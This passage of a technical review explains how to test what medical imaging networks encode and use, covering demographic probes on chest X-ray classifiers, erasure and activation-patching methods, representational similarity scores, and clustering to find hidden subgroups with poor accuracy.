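Race was almost as easy to read from the ImageNet network, which had not been trained on X-rays, as from the disease network. General-purpose image features are therefore enough to explain the score. Using only random weights as a baseline could have suggested that the network learned about race by learning to detect disease.

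*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes read race from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76 using DINOv2, a general image model, and 0.78 using RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays.

Sutariya and Petersen go too far when they take the match with ImageNet to mean that disease networks learned racial shortcuts to a minor degree, if at all. The ImageNet baseline helps to show what training added, but an output layer can also use information that was available before training. The full 0.78 is therefore relevant to what the output layer can use, not just the difference from ImageNet.

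The score also depends on which X-rays are used. Sutariya and Petersen used one frontal image per patient and a test set balanced by race and disease, and got a race AUROC of only 0.639. Their study differed from Glocker and colleagues' in several ways, but part of the earlier score may have come from variables associated with race, such as the angle of the X-ray.

### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

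Glocker and colleagues describe three scenarios to explain why a successful probe does not show that a network uses the probed variable. Suppose a network sorts caps by colour and has two activations available, x₁ and x₂.

In the first scenario, the tasks use *separate features*. Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour keeps only x₁, so a probe for shape fails.

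In the second, the tasks have *shared features* but combine them differently:

| Cap | x₁ | x₂ | Colour: x₁ + x₂ | Shape: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red round | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue square | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Blue round | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A probe can read shape perfectly from x₁ − x₂, but shape has no effect on the sorting. The network's output is x₁ + x₂, which stays the same when a red round cap is replaced with a red square one.

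In the third scenario, the tasks have *shared outputs*. Colour and shape depend on nearly the same combination of x₁ and x₂, so solving one task largely solves the other. Here the network may well use shape to predict colour. The probe succeeds in both the second and third scenarios, so we can't distinguish them even from a perfect score.

### Further tests of the X-ray network

Glocker and colleagues then examined whether disease and race had shared outputs. They first trained a *multitask* network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as the original network, which suggests that information about race and sex did not help. Race and sex were easier to read from the multitask network, with AUROCs about 0.17 and 0.07 higher, respectively, so the original network probably did not already contain all of that information.

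Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. In the disease network, the first component separated patients with and without disease, and plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex. In the multitask network, the first component varied mostly with sex, the second with disease, and the third and fourth with race. The important result is that patients of different races had similar values on the disease component. The right angles between components are not evidence, because the method always produces them.

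The separation was incomplete. Statistical tests showed that Asian and Black patients differed on the disease network's first component, and that the network's output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) differed by race. The result also may not apply to other networks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports larger differences by race and sex in a general-purpose X-ray model than in the CheXpert disease network.

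Finally, the researchers tested whether errors differed between groups. They set one threshold for all patients, which gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient who has a finding but whom the network labels as having none. On CheXpert, the false positive rate for this label was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White and Asian patients. But Black patients in the data were younger on average, and disease rates differed between the groups.

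The researchers therefore resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease rates. The rate for "no finding" became 20% in all three groups, so the original gap probably came from the make-up of the test set. For pleural effusion, a gap remained. The network detected 72% of cases in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. Such a gap could also come from label errors, which resampling can't correct.

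Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they did not rule it out. They compare the frozen-network probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a network that uses race must give a positive result, but a positive result doesn't prove that the network uses race.

In its earlier layers, a network can use information that probes barely detect, as in the networks that counted objects, so a weak probe result there doesn't show that the network doesn't use the variable. The last hidden layer is a good place for a linear probe because the output layer also computes weighted sums. If the average output differs between two groups, the direction that the output layer uses separates them at least slightly, and a probe with enough data should detect this.

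### What a failed probe can exclude

A failed linear probe shows only that this probe could not read the variable from the chosen layer, with these labels and this much data. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence that the variable is absent. The Othello probes failed because of their labels, and the full fractal of beliefs about the XOR process appeared only when researchers combined all the layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

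Sample size also matters. If a probe for a balanced yes/no variable is right for 55 of 100 test patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, which includes both chance and a fairly strong signal. With 10,000 patients and the same accuracy, it runs from about 54% to 56%. A report of a failed probe should therefore give the upper end of this interval.

If a probe fails to find a variable, an auditor can strengthen that result by running the same procedure on an about equally rare variable that the network is known to encode. If the probe finds the known variable, a fault in the procedure is less likely. The auditor should then test for the missing variable in other layers, with other ways of labelling it and with a nonlinear probe.

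If all of these fail at a layer that everything must pass through, such as the last hidden layer of the X-ray network, the information may be gone. If so, no later layer can recover it, and the output can't depend on it. Failed probes can make this conclusion more likely but can't prove it, because a different probe might succeed.

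## Test whether the network uses what it encodes

To find out whether a network uses a variable that a probe can read, researchers can remove the variable from the hidden representation, swap in its value from another input, or edit the input. All three methods can mislead, usually because they change more or less than intended.

### Removing the linear component

*Residualisation* predicts each activation from the variable with a linear regression and then subtracts the prediction. For a yes/no variable, this means subtracting each group's average activations from the activations in that group. Both groups then have the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart.

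In the earlier cap sorter, the output is x₁ + x₂ (positive for red caps), and a probe can read shape from x₁ − x₂. The average is (0.5, −0.5) for the two kinds of square cap and (−0.5, 0.5) for the two kinds of round cap. Subtracting the average for its shape from each cap removes the shape information. This moves the red square from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), but its output is still 1. The other three outputs don't change either, so the sorter does not use shape.

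This test works because colour and shape are unrelated among the four caps. Suppose the test set instead has 9 red rounds, 9 blue squares, 1 red square and 1 blue round. The averages are now (0.1, −0.9) for squares and (−0.1, 0.9) for rounds.

| Cap | Number | Output before | Output after removing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red round | 9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue square | 9 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
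| Blue round | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |

The sorter still doesn't use shape, but removing shape cuts the output by four fifths for 18 of the 20 caps. With a little noise, some of those caps would go into the wrong bin, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the sorter relied on shape. Calculating the averages from examples that balance the two variables avoids this.

Linear removal can also leave information behind. If squares have activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and rounds have (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often, both groups average (0, 0). Residualisation therefore changes nothing, and a later nonlinear layer can still distinguish the shapes.

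The result also depends on whether the researchers retrain the output layer after removing the variable. A retrained layer can make up for the loss by relying on other variables, so a small drop in accuracy means that a new classifier can do without the variable, although the original one may have used it. Without retraining, part of any drop may come from giving the output layer activations unlike those it was trained on.

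### Iterative nullspace projection

One round of removal often leaves other directions from which a probe can read the variable. Iterative nullspace projection removes these one after another:

1. Train a linear probe, which gives a direction w.
2. Replace each activation vector h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing the most common value.
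4. Feed the final vectors to the rest of the network and measure the change in its output.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. In the other, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can account for the damage.

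Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, which is high because the words it had to predict were visible in the text.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common value | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
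| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected where phrases start and end with accuracy well above the baseline, but removing this information did not harm the network's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (about 0.09), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But when the researchers hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

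The large drops in accuracy are less reliable evidence of use than they look. Removing grammatical roles took out 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties tested. For grammatical roles, accuracy fell to 4.7% with random directions and 8.7% with targeted ones, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses those roles.

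They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes information so that no linear classifier can recover the variable from the data used to fit LEACE. Removing grammatical roles lowered word accuracy to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical roles, but much less than the original drop to 7% suggested.

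Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured such side effects in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They trained separate probes to check whether an intervention had fully changed the target variable (completeness) and left another variable alone (selectivity). The best score for each is 1. In BERT's last layer, nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method, which uses the same probe directions to push activations to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity.

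Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it creates a state that no input can produce. An English noun such as "boy" can become "boys", but it can't lack grammatical number. Their checking probes weren't trained on such states, which may have lowered the scores for removal. Still, the comparison is a good reason to change a variable's value where possible instead of erasing it.

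### Swapping activations between inputs

*Activation patching* takes the new value from a real input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save the model's activations on the Eiffel Tower prompt, then run the model on the Colosseum prompt with the activation vector at one layer and one word replaced by the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to change the answer. Researchers can locate the information by repeating this for each layer and word. Barez and colleagues point out that patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas removal tests what happens without it.

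Replacing a whole vector swaps everything in it, so the two inputs should differ only in the variable of interest. Alternatively, researchers can swap just the part of the vector that holds the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write this as

ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D)A·h_target + D·A·h_source)

The matrix A re-expresses the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. D selects the coordinates to swap, I − D selects the rest, and A⁻¹ converts the result back to the original coordinates.

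For the cap sorter, the new coordinates are x₁ + x₂ for colour and x₁ − x₂ for shape. A red square cap has the coordinates (1, 1) and a blue round cap has (−1, −1). Copying the blue cap's shape into the red cap's representation gives (1, −1), which represents a red round cap, and the output remains 1. Copying the blue cap's colour instead gives (−1, 1), which represents a blue square cap, and the output becomes −1. The sorter therefore uses colour and not shape.

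In this example, every swap produces the representation of a real cap, but that isn't guaranteed. If all the natural activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce activations outside the natural range. These are harmless if later layers are unaffected by the difference, but they can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

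In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. Liu and Chen then ran an automatic search for directions along which swapping activations would change "he" to "she" or the reverse, and switched the pathways off to find out which swaps depended on them. For pathways that produced unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through the planted pathway. Measuring how far the swapped activations lay from their natural neighbours did not identify these swaps.

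Models without planted pathways gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on unusual activity in individual units. The figure rose to about 30% in one test of verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had barred the search from using the model's normal direction. The check can also miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. A direction found by searching for one that produces the desired answer is therefore weaker evidence than one the researchers chose beforehand.

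A swap that has no effect is not conclusive either, because a network can hold the same information in more than one place.

### Editing the input

Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and compare its outputs for two inputs that differ in only one variable. For the caps, they could paint a red square blue and photograph it again. This tests the whole network without requiring access to its activations, but the edit must change only that variable.

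Researchers cannot give a patient pneumonia for an experiment, so *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edits the X-ray instead. The tool combines a model that generates chest X-rays from text with a method for modifying existing images. Given a real X-ray and a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass", it produces a version of that X-ray with the mass added.

Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic. The tool added the requested condition in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions, but less often for emphysema and lung nodules, which the researchers then dropped. The reader study included no real X-rays for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

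The researchers took X-rays without any findings and made six edited versions of each, adding one condition to each version. They gave all seven images to four existing networks. Adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others in every network. In Ark+, the least affected of the two large general-purpose models, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

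Cooke and colleagues conclude that the networks use one disease as a shortcut for another, but part of the effect could come from the edits. For most of the other conditions, the readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images, and they saw one in 92% when the prompt asked for fluid in the lungs. A network's prediction of an enlarged heart in those images may be correct. This does not directly explain why predictions for unrelated conditions such as hernia also rose, but the tool may make other changes that human readers can't see.

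Adding edited images to the training data reduced these effects and improved diagnosis for five of the six conditions on outside data. Each edited image had only one added condition, and retraining also introduced a tendency to underestimate one condition when another was present.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a similar test for the view from which an X-ray was taken. It measures reliance as the share of images for which the network's yes/no diagnosis changes when the view does. When the researchers trained a network on edited images to reduce this reliance, they audited it with images from a different generator, because it might have passed by learning the quirks of the generator used in training. A useful control is to pass images through the generator without changing the variable, to see how much that alone affects the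 predictions.

### What chest X-ray classifiers depend on

Kim and colleagues used residualisation to compare the information X-ray classifiers could use with the information they depended on. They reused the data from their odds-ratio tables, which covered 230,697 images from one Boston hospital, 24 patient attributes (age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnosed conditions) and 10 findings. With six pretrained image models, none of them trained on these images, this gave 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model.

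For each combination, they first trained a linear classifier to detect the finding from the model's frozen activations. They then removed the attribute's linear component and trained a new classifier on what was left. They define the attribute's *dependence* as

dependence = AUROC before removal − AUROC after removal

If the AUROC falls from 0.800 to 0.782, for example, the dependence is 0.018. The table gives averages over all models and findings. The last column shows the average absolute log odds ratio between the attribute and the findings.

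| Attribute | Encoding (probe AUROC) | Dependence | Link to findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 | 0.24 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.38 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to read, had the largest effect. The size of the log odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variance in how much the network depended on an attribute, and adding probe accuracy raised that by less than one percentage point. An auditor can therefore use the odds ratios from the data inventory to decide which attributes to test first.

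The odds ratios can't replace the test, however. Age had a slightly weaker average link to the findings than race (0.23 against 0.24), but the network's dependence on age was 0.012, eight times its dependence on race. When the researchers fitted the relationship between odds ratios and dependence on nine findings and used it to predict dependence for the tenth, it did better than guessing the average for only six of the ten. The odds ratios and the dependence also came from the same hospital, and no public X-ray collection had the diagnoses needed to repeat the analysis elsewhere.

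A large dependence doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, so removing heart failure from the activations also removes legitimate signs of those findings. *Shortcut or Overlap?* addresses this problem for age by combining removal with comparisons between patients matched for age. In a matched sample, age no longer predicts the disease. If removing age still lowers accuracy there, the removal probably also took out signs of the disease.

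A small dependence measured with linear removal may not hold for nonlinear classifiers. After the removal, a nonlinear probe (an MLP) could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, using information that the linear classifiers couldn't use. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear form of nullspace projection. Heart failure and age still had the largest effects, and sex and race had the smallest, at about a fifth of the effect of heart failure.

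These results also apply only to new classifiers trained on frozen models. Developers often continue training the whole model for their own task, and this may change what it uses.

### Encoding and fairness at new hospitals

By contrast, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that medical imaging networks do use demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from the same Boston hospital, with different tasks, settings and training methods. They then probed each frozen network for age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

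The researchers compared the probe's AUROC with the network's *fairness gap*, the difference in error rates between two groups of patients. They measured error as the false positive rate for the label "no finding" (the share of ill patients called healthy) and as the share of missed cases for diseases.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
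| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. But this comparison is between different networks, and a change in training that strengthens encoding may also widen the gap for another reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may encode an attribute without using it to make predictions.

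They also tested the networks on five X-ray collections from elsewhere. Accuracy at the original hospital predicted accuracy on the new data well, but fairness at the original hospital did not reliably predict fairness on the new data. When the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the attribute was age, the correlation between the original and new fairness gaps was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

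The researchers then compared rules for choosing a network that use only the original hospital's data, across 42 combinations of new data set, task and attribute. On average, choosing the network from which a probe predicted the attribute least accurately led to smaller gaps on the new data than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. The training method with the best results penalises a network if a second network can identify the patient's group from the first network's activations.

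Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, stretched and distorted X-rays before training. This made demographic attributes harder to read from the trained networks, and differences in error rate fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. But the distortions affect much more than demographic information, so this study doesn't isolate the cause either.

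### How far the two studies conflict

The results for age conflict little. Age had the third-largest dependence in the study by Kim and colleagues, and two of the three highest correlations in the table from Yang and colleagues involve it. The results differ mainly for race and sex, and much of that difference may come from what the researchers measured.

Kim and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately within each racial group and took the difference between the highest and the lowest. This gap averaged 0.069 over nine models. In the six models used for the removal tests, removing race reduced the average gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. But a model can use race to raise or lower the scores of everyone in a group without changing this gap.

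Suppose a classifier gives two healthy patients in one group scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two ill patients 0.6 and 0.8. In a second, otherwise identical group, it adds 0.15 to every score. The AUROC is 1 within each group, because every ill patient ranks above every healthy one. But at a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second.

Residualisation has the same limitation in reverse. If a linear classifier's weights are fixed, subtracting a group's average activations shifts all of that group's scores equally, so the AUROC within the group can't change. Retraining the classifier can alter the weights, but the choice of measure still made a result close to "no change" very likely. The dependence of 0.0015 doesn't have this flaw because it is calculated from the AUROC over all patients together.

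*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports a removal experiment that measured error rates instead. The researchers used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from frozen models and trained new nonlinear classifiers on the result. With BiomedCLIP, one of the six models that Kim and colleagues used, the underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054. With RAD-DINO it fell from 0.136 to 0.101, although a nonlinear probe could still predict sex almost perfectly.

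Removing demographic information can narrow a gap in error rates between age groups, but the evidence is weaker for race. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044 with BiomedCLIP, though the uncertainty range included no change, and the gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO. The experiment used different X-rays and only three random seeds. It also erased all three attributes together, so any effect is hard to attribute to one of them.

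Kim and colleagues removed an attribute from a finished representation, whereas Yang and colleagues compared networks that had been trained differently. An attribute could affect what a network learns during training even if a new classifier can later do without it. A more direct test would erase race from the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, keep their output layers and thresholds unchanged, and compare each group's error rates at the new hospitals before and after the erasure.

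## Compare the clusters in the data with the clusters in the network

Probes and erasure start from a variable that someone has labelled. Comparing clusters can reveal unlabelled differences, because if a network separates two kinds of X-ray, their activations may form two groups. To compare the data with the network, an auditor can use the distances between all pairs of examples or the groups that the examples form.

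### Comparing all the distances at once

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two descriptions of the same examples. For each description, it fills a table with the similarity of every pair of examples, then measures how strongly the two tables correlate. One description could be the data inventory and the other the activations of a layer. The descriptions can have different numbers of dimensions, because RSA compares only the tables.

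Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a related score for comparing networks, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y both have a row for each example. X has a column for each data variable, and Y has a column for each activation. Every column averages zero. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or their overall size.

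For the four kinds of cap, the columns of X are colour (red 1, blue −1) and shape (square 1, round −1). If a layer has a single activation Y, which is 1 for red caps and −1 for blue ones, then YᵀX is (4, 0) and the numerator of CKA is 16. ‖XᵀX‖ is √32, or 5.66, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 4, so the CKA is 16/(5.66 × 4), or 0.71.

| What the layer represents | CKA with the data |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equally strongly | 1.00 |
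| Colour three times as strongly as shape | 0.78 |
| Colour only | 0.71 |

A probe could recover shape perfectly from the second layer and not at all from the third, yet the layers' CKA scores differ by only 0.07 because CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variation. Kornblith and colleagues consider this an advantage, because training also depends on the scale of each direction. They prove that a score that stays the same under any invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent dimensions as examples.

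Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare small networks that each output two variables. Two networks that both computed hard variables looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. This is a disadvantage when RSA is used for an audit.

A high score doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers removed directions from a network's activations. The CKA score stayed high even after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. Other researchers changed a network's representations to produce CKA scores they had chosen beforehand, and the network's behaviour barely changed.

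Scores can also be high by chance. For two unrelated sets of normally distributed random activations with *d* dimensions and *n* examples, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.5. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this makes wide networks look more similar than narrow ones. When researchers report only the best-matching layer, deep networks also score higher by chance because there are more layers to choose from.

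Their remedy is to repeatedly shuffle the examples in one description, which breaks any real link with the other, and recalculate the score each time. If none of 199 shuffles reaches the observed score, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. If the researchers picked the best layer, they must pick it again after each shuffle. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that this correction can reverse a trend, because the threshold tends to follow the highest chance level when chance levels differ between layers. Choosing one layer in advance avoids the problem.

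After the correction, Gröger and colleagues found that measures like CKA showed much less convergence between image and language models than had been reported. The models still showed agreement in which examples were each other's nearest neighbours. For k neighbours among n examples, the agreement expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of the network's width. With 10 neighbours among 1,001 examples, that is 1%. Comparing neighbours is therefore safer than relying on a single score for all the distances.

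### Comparing groups within a class

An auditor can look for subclasses by clustering the network's activations on the examples of one labelled class and comparing the clusters with subclasses that someone has labelled for the purpose. A common method, k-means, starts with *k* centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The subclass labels have to come from elsewhere because these clusters describe only the network.

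*Purity* is the share of examples that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) instead counts pairs of examples that are together in both groupings:

ARI = (pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

The maximum is the average, over the two groupings, of the number of pairs that share a group. Suppose a class of 100 square caps contains 80 plain caps and 20 with a ridged edge.

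| Clusters found | Purity | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 plain; 20 ridged | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70 plain and 5 ridged; 10 plain and 15 ridged | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 40 plain and 10 ridged; 40 plain and 10 ridged | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 100 clusters of one cap each | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, 2,575 pairs are together in both groupings. The number expected by chance is 2,081 and the maximum is 3,212.5, so the ARI is (2,575 − 2,081)/(3,212.5 − 2,081) = 494/1,131.5, or 0.44. The third row shows that purity can be 0.80 when the clusters are unrelated to ridges, and the last row shows that purity can be perfect when the clusters are useless.

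For a rare subclass, it is also worth reporting the best-matching cluster's *precision* (the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass) and *recall* (the share of the subclass that falls in the cluster). In the second row, precision for ridged caps is 60% and recall is 75%.

### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the problem of unlabelled subclasses "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A data set has hidden stratification when it contains unrecognised groups of cases that may affect training, performance and, most importantly, patients.

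The main example is a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as one of the labels. A radiologist who reviewed the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

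The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. The network was much worse at finding untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

The researchers then tested whether clustering could have found the drains without the radiologist. They ran k-means on the activations just before the output layer for the test images of one class, with two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters with more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one.

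The same method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The network's AUROC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, such as surgical screws, and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. But hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, and joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively. These differences were so small that an auditor who relied on the clusters would have missed both subclasses.

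### GEORGE: train for the worst cluster

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) explains why clusters should reveal at least some hidden failures. If two subclasses had exactly the same distribution of activations, the output layer would misclassify both at the same rate. Unequal error rates therefore imply that the activations differ, though the difference may not be enough for k-means to find the groups, as with MURA.

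Their method, GEORGE, both looks for subclasses and tries to improve the network's performance on them:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Take the activations of its last hidden layer, reduce them to fewer dimensions, and cluster them within each class.
3. Train a new network to minimise the average error (loss) of whichever cluster has the highest, instead of the average over all examples.

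GEORGE chooses the number of clusters with the *silhouette score*. An example's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 indicate well-separated clusters. Standard methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so GEORGE also splits clusters further and discards the splits that look spurious.

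The researchers tested the method on data with known subclasses, which they hid from it. In one task, the network had to tell land birds from water birds in images where 95% of each kind appeared on the matching background. In another, it had to separate digits below 5 from the rest after the researchers had removed 95% of the 8s. In the third, it had to recognise blond hair in photographs where only 6% of the blond people were men.

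| Task | Worst subclass, usual training | Worst subclass, GEORGE | Overall, usual training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Blond hair | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |

The clusters were often crude. The one that best matched blond men contained at least 88% of them, but its precision was low: only about 14% of its members were blond men. When the researchers instead clustered embeddings from a separate pretrained model, precision rose to 93% and accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%, compared with 89.3% when training with the true subclass labels. On the other data sets, clustering the network's own activations worked better.

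Measuring accuracy by cluster also understated the failures. The usual network's accuracy on its worst cluster was 76.8% for birds and 56.7% for blond hair. These figures were well above its accuracy on the worst true subclasses, but still far enough below its overall accuracy to reveal a problem.

GEORGE did not improve results on a fourth data set, of skin lesions, but its clusters were informative. A brightly coloured patch on the skin made 48% of the benign images easy to classify. The AUROC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without these images. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also separated out a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had required a biopsy. The AUROC was only 0.875 for lesions that needed a biopsy.

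### Domino: cluster the errors too

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed *Domino* to find groups of similar examples on which a network makes similar mistakes. It embeds each example with a separate model of images and text, such as CLIP, then clusters the examples by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels. A setting, γ, controls the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embeddings. Domino then searches a list of phrases for the one whose embedding best fits each group.

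The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 cases where they knew which group a network handled badly. The groups were rare, had unreliable labels, or lacked a property that usually accompanied the label. Domino found the right group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the cases with natural images, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first roughly 35% to 41% of the time. But it missed the known group in almost two thirds of all cases, so a Domino search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the network has no such failures.

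On photographs, the share of the ten top-ranked images that belonged to the group was nearly 15 percentage points higher with embeddings from separate models than with the tested network's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the failure came from a correlated property. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that a network that relies on such a property will probably represent it. A network's own activations are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts like the chest drain than for finding rare or mislabelled subclasses.

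### Subgroups in recent medical data

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) removed the true labels from Domino's clustering step so that hospitals could also use it on new, unlabelled images. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Grouping images by the lines missed most of the differences in accuracy, while the groups found by clustering captured the differences caused by the tag.

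On real X-rays, the method found some groups with accuracy below 60%, although accuracy was around 90% in most groups. Accuracy had a narrower range across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex, and the discovered groups did not match those attributes well. In a collection of skin lesion images, accuracy was 5% in one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant images.

These gaps are partly a result of the method, which groups images by the network's predictions and so can put many false alarms together. An accuracy of 5% on 738 images means about 37 correct answers, so the network must have called at least 684 of the 721 benign lesions malignant. The gap between the best and worst of 15 groups will also tend to be larger than the gap between two sexes, even by chance. A useful control would divide the images by prediction alone, split them at random into groups of the same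 sizes, and measure the gap again. Someone would still have to look at the images to find out what those in a group have in common.

### Why a real subclass can disappear

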